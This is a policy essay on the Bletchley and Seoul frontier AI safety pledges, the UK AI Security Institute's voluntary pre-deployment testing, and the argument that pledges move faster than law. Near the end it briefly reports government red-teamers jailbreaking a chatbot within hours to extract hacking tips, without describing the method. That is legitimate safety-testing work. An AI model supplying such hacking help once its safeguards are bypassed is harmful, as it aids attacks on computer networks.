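# Why the UK and South Korea asked AI companies to sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

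## What the companies agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul

The UK and South Korea asked AI companies for safety promises because they believed a state must be able to test the most capable models before release, and it needs the companies' help to do so. Ministers could also get a pledge sooner than they could pass a law. And because the companies are based in many countries, one set of promises could cover firms outside any single parliament's jurisdiction.

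The promises grew out of two summits. The UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea and the UK hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Both dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at both summits, made the fullest case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), a week before Bletchley. He argued that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, chaired the ministers' discussions at Bletchley and co-chaired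 those in Seoul with Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT. In the UK government's press release on the companies' promises, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Lee argued that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the British body that would do the testing. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the time of the Bletchley summit, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth had owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his staff would examine. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold them at a price fixed to the date of his appointment, so he gained nothing from what happened to the company afterwards.

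Matt Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was one of two representatives whom Sunak appointed to prepare the Bletchley summit, and he left that post the week after it. His evidence to MPs on 8 November 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the most detailed insider's account of what the UK thought it had obtained at Bletchley, but it doesn't cover the promises that companies made in Seoul six months later. Clifford said there was a hurry because neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what the models of 2024 would be able to do. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected those models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment.

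### Two texts from Bletchley

The Bletchley agreements and the Seoul commitments are three separate texts with different parties, though people often treat them as one document.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. New Zealand joined in October 2024. No company is a party to it. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through safety testing. It also encourages "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. It asks little more of companies, and it neither names any nor sets a deadline. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the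 risks and to develop policies suited to those risks, which they accepted might differ from country to country. Clifford told MPs that the drafters had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", and he counted China's presence as the gain.

The Bletchley testing statement came a day later, from a much smaller group. It is a chair's statement, in which the UK, as chair of the session, wrote down what the participants had recognised. The governments taking part were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, together with the EU. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists nine companies, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed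 at safety summit*, left Elon Musk's xAI out of its list at the time, though the official page now includes it.

The UK deliberately left China out of this group. Clifford denied that there had been any disagreement and said the reason was jurisdictional, because Chinese AI companies served only customers in China, where Western companies had none. He also said the testing under discussion was "quite intrusive", so the UK wanted only countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation" to take part.

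In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on pre-deployment testing of their next generation of models, meaning testing by people outside the company before release. The wording of the statement is much weaker than either description. Governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. Governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models, before and after deployment, and planned to invest in the capacity to do so "depending on their circumstances". The statement does not commit any company to hand over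 a model by a given date, or to hold back a release until the testers have finished.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which came out the same day, gives a firmer version, in which the participating companies "agreed that they would support" independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models. This is closer to what Sunak and Clifford described, but it is the host's summary of a meeting, and it does not specify who would test, with what access or for how long. The narrower reading seems safer for judging whether a company later broke its word.

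### The Seoul commitments

The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the only one of the three that consists of promises by companies. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories. Before Bletchley, the UK had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists seven that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul commitments turned that one-off request into a standing commitment. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and what it will do about them by the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

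Eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, fall under three "outcomes". Most of the substance is in the first outcome, on identifying and managing risk. It works as a sequence:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
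2. It sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and monitors how close the model is to them.
3. It explains how it will keep risk below those thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by guarding its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may go on developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

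The companies promised to stop work on a model altogether only if they conclude that their safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, so reaching a capability threshold does not by itself require them to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, examines a version of Anthropic's policy in which one threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can still release a model that reaches this threshold once stronger safeguards are in place. OpenAI's policy has two levels. At "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

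The companies set the thresholds themselves. They should do so "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose each threshold and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. In a press release during the summit, the UK government described this as developers taking input from governments and AI safety institutes. No government has a veto, and the company also judges, in the fourth step, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

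The commitments also set no common scale for thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used or some mixture of these, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed one. Two companies could therefore set quite different thresholds for the same danger and both comply. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's release but asked for thresholds to be "interoperable" between companies and countries.

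The second outcome, accountability, takes up a single paragraph. The companies promise to keep their internal governance arrangements under review and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the commitments in the first five paragraphs. The text does not make them answerable to any outside body.

The third outcome is transparency. Companies agreed to publish how they are implementing the other outcomes, but they may hold back details if publishing them would add to the risk, or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the good it did the public. They should pass on what they hold back to trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This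 is plausible to the extent that outsiders can compare the companies' published frameworks.

The last of the eight paragraphs matters most for the British case. Companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company could satisfy this paragraph by disclosing that it never gave AISI access to a model before release. Under the first outcome, companies should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments, but only where appropriate. State testing, the reason Sunak had put first, therefore has less support in the Seoul text than in the looser Bletchley statement. In exchange, the hosts got a deadline, a document that anyone can read, and a promise to stop under stated conditions, all of which Bletchley lacked.

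In addition to the eight paragraphs, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices. These include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights against theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video.

None of the three texts creates a legal duty. The Seoul commitments are explicitly voluntary and include no penalty, inspector or complaints procedure. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. According to the UK government's record, several participants at Bletchley already thought voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course".

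### Who signed

The table gives the signatories by the country of their headquarters. For the first 16 it follows TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
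| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. The UK did more than any other government to bring about the commitments, but it is home government to none of the signatories, unless Google DeepMind, in London, is counted separately from Google. Where the text mentions sharing details with home governments, that means the US government for more than half of the companies. Two of the companies have their headquarters in South Korea.

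The clearest change from Bletchley is the signature of Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, since the testing group at Bletchley had no Chinese member. The Chinese state did not sign, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the countries behind the ministerial statement that closed the Seoul summit.

The four later signatories appeared on the British government's page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, when frameworks were due. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them from the update. Two are Chinese developers of language models. Magic, in California, works on automating code and research, and Nvidia mainly designs the chips on which others train their models. No company appears to have joined or left since. METR still counted twenty companies in December 2025, twelve of which had published a framework,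 and in June 2026 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) showed no update since February 2025.

Two later pledges have names similar to the Seoul commitments and share some of their signatories. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its own summit in February 2026 (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Both pledges are voluntary and separate from the Seoul commitments.

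## Testing models before release: why governments needed the companies

The British case for state testing is that the private companies building the most capable models can't reliably predict what a new one will be able to do, and competition gives them a reason to cut their own testing short. Some of the worst risks also concern national security, and only governments know enough about those risks to test for them. Governments therefore need to examine models before release, but the companies hold the models, so a government with no law to compel access has to ask for it.

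When ministers said that models' abilities were hard to predict, they were largely repeating what the companies had told them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". This is a good reason to test finished models instead of trusting forecasts, but it doesn't settle who should do the testing, because the government couldn't predict the models' abilities either.

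Sunak mentioned competition only briefly, but Clifford gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee an example of its effects. OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing what it could do and whether it was dangerous, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors. Clifford called this responsible, but he thought it had worked only because OpenAI was then the only significant company offering a chat interface to a large language model. By late 2023 it had rivals, and each month of testing delayed the product's release to customers. He expected the commercial pressure to release the next version early to be "very large". The incentive is clear, but Clifford was forecasting from a single case, in which the company did test at length.

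Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department who gave evidence beside Clifford, separated the worry that companies were "marking their own homework" from the worry that they were moving too fast. Even a company that takes its time has an interest in the results of its own tests. Mian welcomed the companies' testing but said the government was wary of relying on it alone. He also argued that the testing methods were new, and that the case for public funding is strongest when a science is at that stage.

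National security is the reason for a government tester in particular, since an independent laboratory could meet all of these other concerns. Clifford said that private companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. To judge whether a model would help someone plan a biological attack, testers need to know which parts of the plan are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak also said that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

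The British government had classified information but very few people who understood the models. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 he had more than 30 technical researchers, and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on his advisory board. He had hired some senior staff from the companies whose models they would test, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

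### The access the UK asked for

Clifford believed testers should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company plans to offer the model through a chatbot, the government should be able to test it through a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, testers need to do that too, because a malicious customer could. If the company plans to let anyone download the whole model, testers need to examine the whole model. Clifford called this a minimum and thought many of the companies would say it didn't go far enough.

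Stephen Metcalfe, an MP on the committee, asked whether a model might learn from the testers' questions and so help someone who meant harm. Clifford replied that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next. The British agreements also provided for "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model.

The UK did not ask for the full model weights "at this stage". Clifford said most companies weren't giving the public the weights, so testers didn't need them to measure the risk to the public. This is reasonable for misuse by ordinary customers but less so for theft, since a thief with the weights could remove safeguards that a tester using a chatbot has to get around. Three leading labs had agreed in the summer of 2023 to give access, but officials were still negotiating the terms of even this narrower request in November.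 Clifford called the terms "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

### Nine companies, and none from China

Seven of the nine companies in the testing session had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The UK added xAI and Mistral, a young French company that favoured releasing models openly and would represent that view in the discussion. Clifford hoped the list would grow to include any developer working so close to the frontier that it couldn't know a system's capabilities while training it.

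China was absent from the testing session because of how the British had divided the second day. Sunak chaired that session for allied governments and the companies, while a Chinese minister attended a parallel session, chaired by Donelan, for all 28 countries on a shared scientific report. Clifford pointed out that Chinese and Western companies served separate markets and that China already controlled its own developers more strictly than any Western country did. He thought Chinese models were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime without security co-operation between the two sides, although the standards might converge.

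Aaron Bell, another MP on the committee, pointed out that the markets might not stay separate. If a Chinese company published a capable model for anyone to download, British users could run a system that no one in the testing group had a right to examine.

### How ministers described the promise

The UK government's accounts of what the companies had agreed became firmer over time and departed further from the text of the testing statement. On the day of the statement, the government announced a "ground-breaking plan" for testing. A week later a minister told the Commons, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), that the UK had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment". In December Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had voluntarily signed up "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

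Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models. He referred her to the statement and said that in it they agreed to provide access consistent with testing for extreme national-security risks. The word "access" does not appear in the statement. Those present may well have understood the agreement that way, but readers could not infer it from the document alone.

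The text was also awkward for the UK. In the version the UK government published, governments' role in testing covers models "developed within their countries", and governments plan to share the results with other countries where a company will deploy the model. Under that wording, the United States would oversee the testing of American models and might share its findings with the UK. Another clause preserves every government's right to protect its own citizens, but it does not give any government a right to access a foreign company's unreleased model.

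British testing of American models therefore depended on separate agreements with individual companies. Sunak seemed to acknowledge this at Bletchley when he welcomed the companies' willingness to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

Clifford acknowledged to Butler that the arrangement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government's position was that the companies had entered into it in good faith and that it continued work begun over the summer.

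### The objection that leading firms gain from shaping the rules

At the December hearing, Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, relayed a worry he had heard from academics at Harvard that a small number of very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan rejected this, citing the companies' voluntary agreement to testing as proof of their good intentions.

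Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, was not persuaded. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" he replied. He said that a large company that has made some advances tends to hinder those behind it, and asked whether Donelan was aware of that risk.

Donelan said that others had raised the concern with her early in the job, so she had consulted widely. The businesses at the summit had ranged from five employees to thousands. She said the government was asking for safety measures at the frontier, not "pulling up the drawbridge" to stop others from getting there. Clifford had made a similar case a month earlier, arguing that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". Small businesses build on other companies' models because they can't afford to train their own, he said, so the burden of testing falls on a few very large corporations.

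This is a good answer for small businesses that use AI models, but a weaker one for a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The arrangement would cover that company as it neared the frontier, and it would have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for complex access agreements. But it could decline as long as testing was voluntary, so the Bletchley arrangement could hardly have shut anyone out. Clark's objection would be stronger if a government made testing a legal condition of release and based the requirements on what the incumbents already did.

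Clark then pointed out that the largest companies had many times more people working to influence the department than it had to respond to them. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had said that about 120 people worked in its dedicated AI teams. Donelan answered that she had brought in staff from civil society and smaller businesses, and that ministers took care over how they divided their time. Her answer addressed whose views the department heard, but AISI can still test an unreleased model only if the company wants it to, which gives AISI a reason to avoid embarrassing the company in public.

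### The testing record since Bletchley

When Donelan gave evidence on 13 December 2023, AISI had evaluated some existing models but none of the next generation, which she said were not yet ready. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that AISI had begun "pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He presented this as carrying out the Bletchley agreement. The tests covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, systems' ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards.

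The fullest public challenge to that account is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which the MPs published on 28 May, a week after the Seoul commitments. It cites a Politico report of 19 April that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. Two days before that report, MPs had asked Donelan in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she had not confirmed any.

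Hogarth's report of 20 May is consistent with Politico's. He wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. His February announcement referred to "models" in the plural, which is harder to reconcile with Politico's account unless AISI had tested several versions from one company. He also changed his description of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. In February he said that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. In May he said that they had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is closer to the Bletchley text.

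The MPs were concerned that, if the reports were true, AISI could not do the work the government had set it up to do. They asked the government to disclose which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had made changes or declined to make them. They also asked it to name any company that had refused access, which they considered a breach of "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. But a company that had not yet handed over a model would have broken the promise, as Clifford described it, only if it then released the model untested, and it would not have broken the published statement at all.

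AISI released very little that would have settled the question. Its first results, published on 20 May, covered models already available to the public, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to name the models or their developers. The results showed that basic attacks could defeat the models' safeguards, but outsiders could not tell which companies needed to improve them.

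Access improved over the rest of the year. By October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had completed "several pre-deployment tests", and in November it reported evaluations of 16 models in its first year. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced systems, so two of the three companies that Politico had reported as holding back had since taken part. The 16 may include models tested after release, because AISI was also regularly evaluating public models. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, noted that AISI had done this without any statutory footing and wanted to work with more companies.

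The total had passed 30 by October 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) described testing before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers. Narayan had been asked for an assessment of how mandatory testing would affect public safety, but did not give one.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement. This is probably the closest the arrangement has come to what Sunak described in 2023, since an American company let British officials examine a dangerous system that the public could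 not use. But Anthropic itself had decided to withhold the model. That spring AISI also published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and on 5 May it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

There is less evidence about what the findings change. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times that his team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. Computer Weekly's reporting fits his account. AISI could still break every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety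 rules across many requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The companies also have their own safety teams, so the improvement isn't all due to AISI.

Fixing a safeguard is also a smaller step than deciding not to release a model. AISI's position from the start, quoted in the MPs' report, was that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Neither Davies nor Narayan gave an example of a company that delayed or cancelled a release because of what AISI found, or said how long the testers usually have before a launch. Time matters for the reason Clifford gave in 2023, because a company under pressure to release a model can shorten the government's testing as easily as its own.

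AISI still has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. Sunak has concluded that the voluntary arrangement works. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025), he said that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the testers in London and that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Six months later he was still telling The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", which is consistent with his opposition to regulation as long as they keep submitting their models for testing.

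## The claim that pledges move faster than laws and treaties

Sunak's opposition to regulation in 2025 went further than his argument at Bletchley, where he defended the pledges as a stopgap while the government worked out what a law should contain. "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster," he told the press at the close of the summit, according to DatacenterDynamics. He added that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for", and that even AI's developers were constantly surprised by it. Labour, then in opposition, wanted binding rules.

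If new models will arrive before a law can be passed, ministers have a good reason to get promises straight away. But this first argument doesn't give them a reason to delay a bill, since they could have asked for the promises and started drafting in the same week. Only the second argument, that governments don't yet know enough to legislate well, supports waiting.

Donelan used both arguments and gave figures for the first. On 13 December 2023 she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a law takes about a year on average in Britain, while the next set of models would come out within six months. "We did not really have a year," she said. She was right about the models, as Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May.

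Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, described a much longer delay. In PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, published the week before Bletchley, he said AI policy could not follow the example of the Online Safety Bill because "things will have moved on a little bit in six years". The government published its first proposals on online safety in October 2017 and introduced the bill in March 2022. It became law 19 months later, six years after the first proposals. Donelan's one year presumably covers only the time a bill spends in Parliament.

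Camrose also drew a different lesson from the delay. He wanted "very, very targeted regulation" whenever evidence showed a problem, and he thought governments had been wrong to restrict genetically modified food so heavily before they knew how safe it was. This is mostly an argument for small laws over one large law, and it supports pledges only until the evidence comes in.

Sunak and Donelan both expected that period to end. Sunak said at Bletchley that regulation should rest on scientific evidence, "and that's why we need to do the work first". Donelan told the MPs that "every Government will have to legislate eventually". On the day the companies signed in Seoul, she said that the summits could help shape British legislation, as Landi reported in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024). The claim was therefore that promises would come first,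 then evidence, then law. Neither said how long gathering the evidence should take. Donelan ruled out a bill in that session of Parliament and declined to set a date for one.

### The thinner comparison with treaties

The hosts hardly compared pledges with treaties. The closest they came was Donelan's reference to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, she had cited the swift international work on the protocol at Bletchley and praised the "even faster" action on AI safety. She was praising governments for their pace, not arguing that a treaty on AI would take too long. Lee Jong-ho's stated reason for the Seoul commitments was that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone, which is unrelated to speed.

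The protocol also shows that treaties can move quickly. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, governments agreed the text nine months later, and it took effect in January 1989. But negotiators had a 1985 framework convention to build on, and only a few companies made the chemicals.

### A law, a treaty and a pledge in one week

In May 2024, a law, a treaty and a pledge on AI were agreed within five days. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted its convention on AI on 17 May. On 21 May, the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act, and the 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments. The table compares how long each took and also includes the Online Safety Act, the example Camrose gave.

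| Text | Starting point | Agreed | First duty or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | May 2024 (6½ months) | February 2025 (15 months) |
| Online Safety Act | Bill introduced, March 2022 | October 2023 (19 months) | March 2025, for illegal content (36 months) |
| Council of Europe AI convention | First negotiating meeting, April 2022 | May 2024 (25 months) | Not in force by February 2025 |
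| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 (37 months) | February 2025 (45 months) |

The hosts were plainly right that pledges can be agreed faster than laws and treaties. The pledge took about half of Donelan's year and less than a fifth of the time the EU needed. This comparison slightly understates the time the pledge took, because the UK had asked leading companies for their safety policies before Bletchley, and the White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023. Counting from July 2023, the pledge still took only ten months.

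The pledges' lead over a law shrinks to a matter of months when measured to the date by which companies had to act. The companies had until the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, just under nine months after Seoul, to publish their safety frameworks. If a British law begun at Bletchley had taken the year Donelan gave as the average, it would have passed in November 2024, three months before that deadline. It would probably not have been in force by the deadline, since regulators usually need time to write guidance, and platforms had no duties on illegal content until 17 months after the Online Safety Act passed.

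The EU AI Act's first binding duties began on 2 February 2025, eight days before the frameworks were due, but they were bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and had little to do with frontier models. The duties closest to the Seoul commitments began in August 2025. They require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The pledge's deadline therefore came about six months before the nearest equivalent legal duties began, even though the EU had started two and a half years earlier.

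The EU's experience also supports Sunak's argument about knowledge. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had finished its law in a year, it would have had no rules for the systems that the Bletchley summit focused on.

The Council of Europe convention is better evidence for the case against treaties. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and it was not yet in force by the Paris summit. It also lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, so even ratification might change little for a frontier developer.

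The value of a pledge's deadline depends on whether companies meet it. Some companies had published their frameworks before they signed, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the pledge can't have produced those documents. The UK government asked for new frameworks only from developers that had not "already done so". By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework ten months after the deadline.

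Donelan was more concerned with speeding up testing than documents, and the pledge did produce some testing quickly. AISI reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing three months after Bletchley, sooner than any law could have required it. But if Politico was right that Anthropic had not given access by April, then Claude 3, one of the models she was hurrying to have tested, was released without AISI testing it.

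### The objections, and the missing testers

In its White Paper of March 2023, the government said it expected to give existing regulators a duty to have "due regard" to its principles for AI, such as safety, transparency and fairness. At the December hearing, Greg Clark asked why the government couldn't pass a one-clause bill to create that duty, and how such a bill could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and that the government would want to deal with other issues at the same time.

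Judging by her answer, the delay was partly a choice. A one-clause bill needn't take a year, and Parliament can move even faster when it agrees a law is needed. The Coronavirus Act 2020 passed within a week of its introduction. But Clark's bill would not have served Bletchley's purpose. No existing regulator tested frontier models, so a duty on regulators would not have given AISI access to them. The exchange is better evidence that speed was not the government's only reason for preferring pledges. Donelan said several times that she feared early rules would stifle innovation, citing the AI Act as a warning, and that concern would apply even to a law passed quickly.

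In an open letter just before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI would affect most. Their complaint is also relevant to speed, since pledges are quick partly because fewer people have a say in them. A bill goes through public debate, amendments and votes in two chambers, while the Seoul text needed agreement only from the two host governments and the companies that would have to comply with it.

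The government's best reply was that a testing law would have achieved little without people to do the testing. A law in 2023 could have required companies to hand over their models, but the department had only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived and would hardly have known what to do with them. Donelan told the MPs that the EU was in this position, because officials in Brussels had told her that their AI Office, the counterpart of AISI, would not be fully functional for two to three years. Their forecast was fair, since the AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, two years and eight months after she spoke.

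The same reply becomes weaker as the testers improve. AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In a speech at Imperial College London the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) offered a historical version of the argument. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills "achieved little" because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

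The factory inspectors are a good example, but they had legal powers that AISI lacks. The Factory Act of 1833, which created their posts, also let them enter mills and make owners comply. AISI's experts examine the models that companies choose to show them.

### Labour's promise to make the commitments binding

The UK's 2024 general election gave some unplanned support to the case for quick pledges. Sunak called the election on 22 May, the second day of the Seoul summit, and Parliament dissolved eight days later. A bill begun at the time of the Bletchley summit would have had less than seven months to pass. Dods Political Intelligence noted that a private member's bill on AI regulation fell at the dissolution. The companies' pledges survived the change of government.

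Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech in July 2024 repeated the aim but announced no bill. That November Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to turn the voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and to make AISI independent of ministers. Such a law was the third step in the order Sunak and Donelan had described, and would have come about two years after Bletchley.

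The bill did not come. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which would delay it by at least another year. Clark had worried about a similar delay in 2023, when Donelan rejected a short bill in favour of a broad one with no date.

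The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, says that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs list ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require incident reports and halt a release. They argue that voluntary co-operation has made AISI's work possible but does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

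By then 36 months had passed since Bletchley, about as long as the EU took to go from a first proposal to an approved law. Speed can explain why the UK began with pledges, but not why it still had only pledges three years later, and ministers have mostly stopped giving speed as the reason.

### What ministers say against a law now

Narayan, who now attends cabinet, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of his reasons was that Britain's copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought this was overstated. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is not forbidden to train. British copyright law also would not stop a company from training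 a model in California and selling it in London.

Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in the Imperial speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". So far the government has legislated in narrower areas, much as Camrose wanted. Narayan cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

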